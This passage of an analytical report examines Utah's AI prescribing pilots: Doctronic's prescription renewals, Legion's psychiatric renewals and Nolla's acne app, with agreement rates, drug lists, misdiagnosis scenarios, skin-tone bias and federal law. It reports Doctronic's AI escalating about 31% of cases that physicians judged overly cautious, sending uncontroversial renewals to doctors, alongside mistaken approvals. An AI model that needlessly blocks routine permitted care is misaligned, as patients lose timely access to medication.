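Agreement was lower when the AI escalated. Physicians considered 69% of escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Combining these rates with the 91% gives the following results for every 100 cases:

| | First physician would renew | First physician wanted more information |
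|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| **AI escalated** | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of cases (kappa about 0.61). The AI recommended renewal in about one in four of the cases in which the first physician wanted more information (6.5 of 25.8 per 100 cases). If only cases in which both physicians objected count as errors, the rate is about one in ten. These failures are hard to see in the 97% figure because most renewals are straightforward.

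Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it eliminated every unnecessary escalation and changed nothing else, the share of cases in which the AI recommends renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a system that escalates less will probably also approve some renewals that physicians would have questioned, so Doctronic should report both unnecessary escalations and mistaken approvals before and after any such change.

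### What the safety record can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. The outside security test mentioned earlier had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

Because physicians approved every prescription, this record doesn't show how safe the AI would be on its own. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of from a renewal, but it may never hear about some injuries. Even if it had detected every injury and found none in 600 renewals, the result would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.5%, by the rule of three.

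Thirteen reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites an October 22 report by the Utah public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. In Phase One, physicians can stop such renewals. In Phase Three, they would review renewals after patients already had their drugs. Physicians who reviewed a random 5% of renewals would have about a 51% chance of missing all 13, and those who reviewed 10% would have a 25% chance.

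Independent review has developed slowly. Health law scholar Michelle Mello criticized the pilot early on for having no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. By summer the state had begun reviewing Doctronic's results, and by October ten volunteer clinicians were doing the review.

These reviewers should decide a sample of cases blind, with access to the patients' regular medical records. Reviewing the AI's notes again would mainly show whether outside clinicians are stricter than Doctronic's.

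Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported new outside evaluators in October. The hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the state's program, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Why the AI completed so few requests

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests Doctronic received from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of a KUER report. That completion rate, below 26%, seems hard to reconcile with the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal.

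Overcaution explains only part of the gap. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said Doctronic often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 2026). But unnecessary escalations made up about 9% of cases in the early results.

The two rates probably have different denominators. The 72% covers only cases the AI decided, while many of the 2,317 requests may have ended earlier because patients failed the identity check, uploaded a label the software couldn't read or gave up. If the AI kept recommending renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, and physicians eventually approved 97% of those recommendations, fewer than 600 completed renewals would mean that it assessed at most about 860 requests. More than 1,400 would then have ended before it reached a decision.

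The AI may also have escalated much more often after the first few months. If it escalated most patients, it may not be suitable for as many as the early results suggested. If most patients instead failed the identity check or gave up, Doctronic could simplify the process without making the AI less cautious.

Some of the three-quarters of patients who did not complete a renewal through the AI may still have gotten their drugs. When the AI declined to recommend renewal without more information, Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress. Some of those patients may then have received their prescriptions the same way they would have without the AI. To measure the effect on access, the state would need to know how many patients eventually got the drug and how long they waited.

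Patients whose drugs are not on the list may be missing from these figures. Nonalgorithmic describes patients choosing their medicine from a menu of listed drugs, so someone who looks for lithium and doesn't find it may leave without making a request. In that case, even perfect data on the 2,317 requests would not show how many people the list excludes. Doctronic could count them by letting patients type in the drug they need before they see the menu.

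### The Medical Licensing Board's case for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it opened, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the medical board. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. Without that judgment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

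The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press a more concrete example. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A drug that suited the patient six months ago may no longer be appropriate.

The Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every prescription. It therefore believed the pilot met the normal standard of care. It also invited the board to help review the data, and the two later formed a joint working group.

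The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to later phases. A physician's approval protects patients only when it comes before the prescription. The board's objection also applies partly to ordinary practice, since busy clinics often renew drugs after a quick look. The main question is whether the AI's interview catches changes that a rushed physician would miss, or misses changes the physician would catch, and agreement rates alone can't answer it.

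The dispute was also about who should supervise the pilot. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the pilot's oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the licensing board, urging it to press for stronger safeguards.

### Pharmacist refills and missed medication

In its May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared Doctronic with other ways of getting a refill. Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, either for 30 days or in the amount last dispensed. Pharmacists don't need the patient's full medical record to do this, so the office argued that requiring Doctronic to have it would hold the AI to a higher standard than pharmacists.

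The comparison shows that Utah already accepts some renewals based on limited information. But an emergency refill gives the patient time to reach a prescriber, while a 90-day renewal from Doctronic can replace that contact. The office also acknowledged that pharmacists talk to patients in person and may know their history, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's service is designed for.

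The office's other main argument was that going without medication is also dangerous, citing an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. This is a serious reason to make renewals easier, but the estimate is a poor guide to how many deaths Doctronic could prevent. People miss doses because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness as well as expired prescriptions. Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that figure included people who couldn't afford the drug.

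The pilot could provide much better evidence. Prescription records show when a patient's supply should run out and when the next one begins, so the state could compare the gaps between supplies before and after patients start using Doctronic. In the spring, the state acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

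In the memorandum, the office considered three policies on medical records. It could require Doctronic to obtain a patient's record or provide a free telehealth appointment, require it only to offer these and document why patients refused, or leave the rules unchanged. The office chose the second because it worried that the first would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Those patients could still have had the free appointment under the first policy, which weakens this concern.

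### Does the list exclude drugs that need blood tests?

The office also argued that full records would add little safety because the approved list already excluded the drugs for which they mattered most, including those requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

Schedule C excludes several drugs that require close monitoring, including warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which was a sensible way to reduce risk. But it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Doctors set its dose using blood tests, which they usually repeat at least once a year. It also includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium levels, so doctors regularly test the blood of patients who take it.

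Of the 192 lines, 29 (15%) contain drugs that doctors ordinarily monitor with blood tests. Nineteen contain diuretics or drugs of the same types as lisinopril and losartan, for which doctors check kidney function and blood salts. Eight contain diabetes drugs, whose effect doctors track with blood sugar tests, and two contain thyroid hormones. These drugs probably make up a larger share of requests, because levothyroxine, lisinopril and metformin are among the most commonly prescribed drugs in the US.

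The office's proposals also conflict with its claim. In the same memorandum, the office lists thyroid and kidney tests among the useful information in a medical record, and proposes requiring a blood test for one of the listed diuretics. The agreement also has the AI ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests, which would be unnecessary if none of the listed drugs needed them.

A patient may remember having a blood test without knowing the result. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials to show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The early results support this concern, because some physicians who declined to immediately approve a renewal wanted to see laboratory results.

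The office could have required test results only for the drugs that need them. Someone renewing an allergy spray wouldn't need any, while someone renewing levothyroxine could upload a recent thyroid test or see a clinician. This would exclude far fewer people than requiring a full medical record for every renewal.

### How the state proposed to revise the list

The memorandum did propose such conditions for a few drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about them:

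| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, possible bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs and medical procedures, and escalate if any answer is yes. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, and a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year |
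| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Ban automated renewal of short tapering courses. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Require a test of kidney function and blood salts within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms, but it can cause fatal ones in people with damaged hearts. A drug that suited a patient when it was last prescribed may therefore be dangerous if the patient has since had a heart attack. Doctronic staff and several Utah clinicians had reviewed the list before launch, and the clinicians had some other drugs removed. Flecainide stayed on the list, which shows that a few experts can miss a problem in 192 lines.

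The other proposals make the list more detailed instead of shorter. The AI could still renew a blood thinner such as apixaban for patients who meet the drug's conditions, and it would refer other patients to a physician. This is better for common drugs because removing apixaban from the list would deny automated renewals to many stable patients. It also gives physicians more precise entries to review than a drug name and a diagnosis.

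But the changes cover only the drugs that critics had named. The memorandum proposes new checks for clopidogrel but not for ticagrelor, a listed drug that also stops platelets from clotting. It would require a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for spironolactone, furosemide or hydrochlorothiazide. The state should have applied each condition to every listed drug with the same risk, unless it had a clinical reason for an exception.

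The procedure for revising the list could also be clearer. The state's AI director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, but another clause requires both parties to sign any change to the agreement. Schedule C is separate from the proposal, so it is somewhat unclear whether the state can remove a drug without Doctronic's consent. This might not matter much in an emergency, because the state can impose additional safeguards or end the pilot.

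Utah can act faster than the British authorities, who took 12 to 17 months to change the nurses' list. The office proposed removing flecainide 16 days after the licensing board's letter. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs, one fewer than in Schedule C, which is consistent with flecainide having been removed.

When a drug is removed from the list, patients who were already using the service can no longer renew it there. Someone with 30 days of flecainide left needs to know immediately, because suddenly stopping a heart rhythm drug can be dangerous. The state should therefore require Doctronic to contact every affected patient and offer an appointment before their supply runs out.

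Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic also hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system has proved safe. But safe renewals of allergy tablets provide little evidence about these drugs, whose doses doctors often raise in steps. Each addition should have its own review of early cases, which is another reason to count Phase One cases by drug class.

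The memorandum also proposed changing Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, most patients could have claimed no more than $200. Doctronic has what it calls the first malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, but insurance is of limited use to patients if the terms prevent them from making a claim.

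### Legion Health and August AI

Legion Health's pilot covers far fewer drugs, all of them maintenance psychiatric treatments, so it excludes the blood pressure, thyroid and blood-thinning drugs that caused most of the dispute over Doctronic. Legion was still among the state's pilots in October, and according to Bruce, August AI was too.

Doctronic's list probably overlaps with that of Legion, which specializes in psychiatric care. The mental health class in Schedule C includes 12 drugs for depression or anxiety, among them sertraline and fluoxetine, so a patient who takes sertraline could use Doctronic's general service.

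Missing laboratory results matter less for most antidepressant renewals. The AI mainly needs to find out whether the patient's mood has worsened, whether they have had thoughts of suicide and whether they have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. A conversation can reveal all of this if the patient answers honestly. But patients who are becoming manic may feel unusually well and report that the drug is working, and those who are suicidal may hide it. Limiting the AI to a short list of relatively safe antidepressants does little to help it recognize these patients.

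## First prescriptions for acne chosen by AI from approved treatments

The software in Nolla's acne pilot has a harder job than Doctronic's or Legion's because no clinician has diagnosed the patient beforehand. The AI has to decide whether the patient has acne, and whether a cream or gel is enough, before an approved list is useful.

Adults in Utah who use the Nolla Derm app verify their identity, give consent, fill out a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). About 10 to 15 minutes later, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI covers only mild to moderate acne and chooses among preapproved treatment pathways, all applied to the skin.

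Approving a treatment pathway can be safer than approving a list of drug names because a pathway can specify which treatments go together. The American Academy of Dermatology's acne guideline (Reynolds, 2024) advises against using a topical antibiotic such as clindamycin alone, since bacteria can become resistant. A pathway could always add benzoyl peroxide, which reduces that risk, whereas a list of drug names would let the software prescribe clindamycin by itself.

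The AI must pass a case to a doctor if it cannot "confidently select a treatment", according to a news summary that forum user Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*. This rule applies only when the software has low confidence, so it does not protect a patient whom the software misdiagnoses with high confidence.

Nolla's proposal and safety protocol form Schedule B of its agreement with the state, which makes them binding on the company. The agreement runs for 12 months. It bars Nolla from selling patients' data and from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's customers did not have this liability protection at first.

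### Three stages of physician review

Published accounts of the stages differ. ABC News quotes the company's own description:

| Stage | Company's description | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 patients. Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. Lasts at least four weeks | One physician (ASCO AI in Oncology) |
| Two | Up to 500 patients. A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. Lasts at least eight weeks | 500 patients, with daily reviews (ASCO AI in Oncology); about 500 more patients (KSL) |
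| Three | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | Weekly reviews of a sample (ASCO AI in Oncology) |

Two physicians probably review each early prescription, as the company says, since its description is the most specific. "Up to 500 patients" could mean 500 more patients or a running total of 500, which would leave 400 for stage two. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers approximately the next 500 patients, which favors the first reading. The number in Schedule B is binding, but the difference matters little for safety. If no patients were seriously harmed, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate of serious harm of 0.75% after 400 patients and 0.6% after 500.

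TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the AI as prescribing "without direct human oversight", but this applies only from stage two.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is an improvement on Doctronic's agreement, which has no pass mark. But 100 patients are too few for a precise test. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would reach at least 95 out of 100 about 29% of the time. The safety target is easier to meet, because acne creams rarely cause serious adverse events even when they are the wrong treatment.

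Four weeks is also too short to find out whether the treatment works, since most acne creams take six weeks to three months. The state could approve stage two before anyone knows whether the first patients' skin has improved. By the end of stage two, those patients will have had at least 12 weeks of treatment, so the state should ask for their results before it approves stage three.

In stage three, a patient who stops using the app because the cream barely worked may never report a side effect or reach a clinician. A physician would then see the case only if it was in the 10% sample.

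The pilot began on October 5, 2026, so stage three cannot start before December 28 under the company's minimum durations. No results appear to be public as of early December. Utah's AI director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that Nolla sends the state monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The reports would be much more useful if they also included how many applicants the AI turned away or escalated, and why.

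Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's program and could check these reports. Their contracts have them test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

### What the 96% figure leaves open

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real-world cases. It is unclear from the claim which cases and clinicians were involved, whether the clinicians decided before seeing the AI's answer, how many treatments the AI could choose from, or whether the figure includes patients the AI declined to treat.

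Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the 96% comes from those cases, chance error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so how the clinicians judged the cases matters much more than the sample size.

The cases may have come from the company's earlier services. Nolla treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, according to Athletech News, and then launched an acne app in more than 40 US states. It described its service at the time as combining AI with clinician oversight. Clinicians in such a service would probably have seen the AI's recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, which tends to raise agreement. They may also have treated patients whom the Utah pilot excludes, or prescribed tablets that it does not allow, in which case the 96% would come from a different task than the pilot's.

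High agreement is also easy to achieve when one treatment suits most patients. Reynolds strongly recommends both benzoyl peroxide and retinoids, the group of drugs that includes tretinoin. If dermatologists would accept that combination for 90% of adults with mild to moderate acne, a program that recommended it to all of them without looking at their photographs would get 90% agreement. Nolla's 96% would be only six percentage points higher.

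The disagreements would be more informative than the agreement rate. In 10,000 cases, 96% agreement leaves 400 in which clinicians wanted something else. The errors were minor if clinicians usually preferred another cream, but if they usually thought the patient had a different disease, the errors were in diagnosis, which the approved list does not safeguard.

Nolla could get a better figure from stage one with little extra work. Two physicians already review each case, so one could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Nolla could also publish how often the two physicians agree with each other, which would show whether 95% is a demanding target.

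### Why diagnosis carries most of the risk

An acne patient who gets azelaic acid when tretinoin would have been slightly better loses little. The patients most likely to come to harm are those who don't have acne, or who have a kind that creams can't control. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes the app as diagnosing acne, so the protection its approved list offers depends on that diagnosis being correct.

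Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them have a condition other than acne. If the AI recognizes 40 of those 50, it prescribes acne treatment to the remaining 960 people, ten of whom have another condition. Even if the reviewing physicians caught all ten, agreement would fall by only about one percentage point. The pilot could easily meet its 95% target without anyone looking into these errors.

Most of the ten would have harmless conditions, such as irritated hair follicles. But basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can look like a pimple that never heals. Athletech News reports that Nolla's system flagged thousands of suspicious lesions in Norway, so the company has some experience with this problem. The number of lesions the system missed would be a better measure of safety than the number it flagged.

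### Rosacea that looks like acne

A 46-year-old man has red bumps on his cheeks and nose but no blackheads. His face flushes when he drinks coffee or eats spicy food, and his eyes often feel gritty. A dermatologist would suspect rosacea and usually treat it with a drug such as metronidazole, ivermectin or azelaic acid.

The approved list limits how much a misdiagnosis can harm the patient, but does not prevent the misdiagnosis. If the AI wrongly diagnoses acne and chooses tretinoin, his skin will probably burn and peel. If it chooses azelaic acid, which treats both acne and his actual condition, he may improve, and nobody will notice the wrong diagnosis.

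The more serious risk is to his eyes. Rosacea can inflame the eyelids and occasionally damage the cornea, and none of the acne creams treats that. The eligibility rules that Utah describes wouldn't exclude him, because he is an adult, has no contraindication that he knows of and scores as moderate. The AI would have to notice that he has no blackheads, or ask about flushing and his eyes. Those two questions would catch many patients like him, and ordinary code could escalate anyone who answers yes.

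### Moderate acne that leaves scars

A 22-year-old man has acne that a dermatologist would grade 3, or moderate, and it is leaving pitted scars. Reynolds strongly recommends isotretinoin for acne that causes scarring, even when the acne is not severe.

The eligibility check excludes patients who score above 3.5, but the score measures how bad the acne looks now and not scarring, so this patient passes. The list then keeps the AI from prescribing him isotretinoin. That restriction is sensible for such a risky drug, but neither the list nor the check gets him the treatment he needs.

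Escalation can help this patient. Fadul told KSL that cases needing drugs that aren't applied to the skin go to his team. The weekly check-ins may send the patient there too late, because he could spend three months finding out that a cream has failed, and any scars that form in that time are permanent. The app should ask about scarring at the start and escalate anyone who reports it.

Isotretinoin may have become somewhat easier to get from a clinician. In February 2026, the FDA approved changes to the drug's safety program that aim to reduce the burden on patients and prescribers, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Approved Modifications to iPLEDGE REMS Program for Isotretinoin Products* (2026). The changes were due to take effect 180 days later, in August.

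The software can also miss patients with severe acne if it misreads their photographs. If its scores varied around a dermatologist's with a standard deviation of half a point, about 16% of patients with a true score of 4 would score below 3.5.

### Pregnancy, known and unknown

A 29-year-old woman wants treatment for mild acne and is trying to become pregnant. The approved list protects her more than it protects the other three patients. It excludes isotretinoin, which often causes severe birth defects, and oral drugs such as spironolactone and doxycycline, which doctors avoid in pregnancy. These exclusions protect her even if she is already pregnant and doesn't know it.

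The eligibility check blocks patients who report that they are pregnant or breastfeeding, but as Utah describes it, the rule does not cover someone who is trying to conceive, so she could receive tretinoin. Very little of the drug passes through the skin, and studies have not shown that using it on the skin causes birth defects, but doctors generally advise against it in pregnancy as a precaution. Tazarotene, another retinoid cream, would be a worse choice because its label rules out use in pregnancy. Physicians should leave tazarotene off the list or require a negative pregnancy test.

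A better rule would offer azelaic acid to anyone who might become pregnant soon, since doctors generally consider it suitable during pregnancy. The app could also ask about pregnancy at each weekly check-in, instead of relying on an answer from months earlier.

### Acne with signs of a hormonal disorder

Ellen's monthly flares suggest that hormones affect her acne, but she is otherwise healthy. Another 24-year-old woman has acne along her jaw, irregular periods and new dark hair on her chin. These are typical signs of polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder that can reduce fertility and raises the risk of diabetes. Most people with acne don't need hormone tests, but doctors usually order them for patients with signs like these.

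Reynolds conditionally recommends spironolactone and combined birth control pills for acne, and the AI can prescribe neither. A clinician who recognized the syndrome could prescribe them, test the patient's blood sugar, and discuss her plans for having children.

Neither the list nor the eligibility rules that Utah describes would protect her. Her acne is moderate, every drug on the list is safe for her, and her face scan doesn't show whether her periods are normal. If the cream clears her skin, that could make matters worse, because her check-ins will look like a success and she may have no further reason to see a doctor. Asking about periods, hair growth and sudden changes such as a deepening voice would find many such patients. Sudden changes like these can be a sign of a hormone-producing tumor.

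Nolla is considering prescribing birth control, according to KSL. That could help some women with hormonal acne, but combined pills can cause blood clots, and the AI would have to ask about smoking, migraines and blood pressure. The safety record of acne creams would be very weak evidence of how well the AI screens patients for the pill.

### Photographs and skin tone

Skin diseases can look different on darker skin, and both doctors and AI systems have often been trained on fewer examples of it. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three AI systems on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests. The systems did worse on dark skin, but further training on the diverse images closed the gap. The disparity therefore comes partly from training data and may be smaller in newer systems.

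A human reviewer may not catch such errors. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. AI suggestions made both groups more accurate, but widened the gap between light and dark skin among primary care physicians.

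Neither study focused on acne, which is easier to recognize than many of the diseases they included. But redness is harder to see on dark skin in photographs, so software could underestimate severity and accept a patient who needs a clinician. Inflamed spots often leave dark marks that last for months, and irritation from a retinoid can do the same, so a badly chosen strength is more harmful.

Nolla's experience in Norway probably included relatively few patients with dark skin, and Utah may not add many. Black people make up roughly 1.5% of the state's population. If the first 100 patients reflected that share, there would be about a 22% chance that none was Black. An overall agreement rate could therefore stay above 95% even if the AI did badly for these patients. Nolla should report its results by skin tone and, if necessary, recruit more patients with darker skin before stage three.

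### Low-risk drugs and scarce dermatologists

The first argument for the pilot is that the drugs can do little harm. Americans can buy benzoyl peroxide without a prescription, and since 2016 they have also been able to buy adapalene, a retinoid similar to tretinoin, this way. If people can safely choose these treatments for themselves, an AI that asks some medical questions first is unlikely to make the choice more dangerous.

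The benefit is also limited because anyone in Utah can already buy two of the guideline's main treatments without seeing a dermatologist. The AI adds a diagnosis, somewhat stronger drugs and regular follow-up. These may well help people who don't know what to buy or who give up too early. To show that they do, Nolla would need to compare its patients with people who follow the same guideline using drugstore products.

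Even so, access to dermatologists is a real problem. People often wait weeks or months for an appointment, and a typical visit costs $150 to $300, according to the news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted. Nolla charges $4.99 a month, but the price may not last, since ABC News describes it as a discounted rate and Nolla's earlier app cost $59 a month. Fadul also argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases have more time for melanoma. This is plausible if the AI escalates few patients, but a cautious system could send dermatologists many people who would otherwise buy a cream at a drugstore.

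The state also seems to have prepared this pilot better than Doctronic's. Boyd told KSL that members of Utah's medical licensing board helped develop it, but the board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it opened. Practicing physicians and dermatologists reviewed the program's design, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to provide a demonstration version that the office can try to break.

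American Medical Association chief executive John Whyte argues that AI tools shouldn't practice medicine autonomously. His objection is less persuasive for a retinoid cream than for a blood thinner, but it becomes stronger if Nolla expands, as Fadul hopes, to patients as young as 13 and perhaps to urinary tract infections and influenza. A missed kidney infection can put a patient in the hospital within days, before a weekly check-in or a monthly sample would reveal it.

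### Does federal law allow it?

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules, but Nolla remains subject to federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the federal questions of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

Nolla's app appears to be a medical device under federal law, which generally covers software that diagnoses or treats disease. A 2016 law exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions, but not those that analyze medical images. Exempt programs must also let a health professional review the basis for each recommendation. Nolla's app analyzes scans of patients' faces and, from stage two, sends out prescriptions before any professional has seen them.

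Utah does not appear to require FDA clearance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* lists it only as one example of the evidence applicants can provide.

Whether software is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as performing a "comprehensive medical assessment". Nolla's app goes further by making the original diagnosis.

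The second question depends on a federal requirement that prescription drugs be dispensed only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". States normally decide who may prescribe, which favors Utah. But Utah has not licensed Nolla's AI. It has only agreed not to enforce some of its rules, and it is unclear whether that satisfies the federal requirement. Nolla could argue that its physicians are the real prescribers. This is convincing in stage one, when they approve every prescription, but much less so in stage three, when they never see most prescriptions.

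A bill from Representative David Schweikert would settle the question by counting an AI as a practitioner if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025) describes the bill as potentially reshaping medical practice. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill does not prove that current law forbids AI prescribing, because legislators also write bills to clarify what is already legal. Under the bill, Utah's authorization would not be enough without FDA approval or clearance.

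If the FDA or a court ruled against the pilot, pharmacies might have to stop filling the AI's prescriptions at short notice. Acne patients could switch to over-the-counter adapalene while they looked for a doctor. Patients who relied on an AI for birth control would have far less time to find a replacement.
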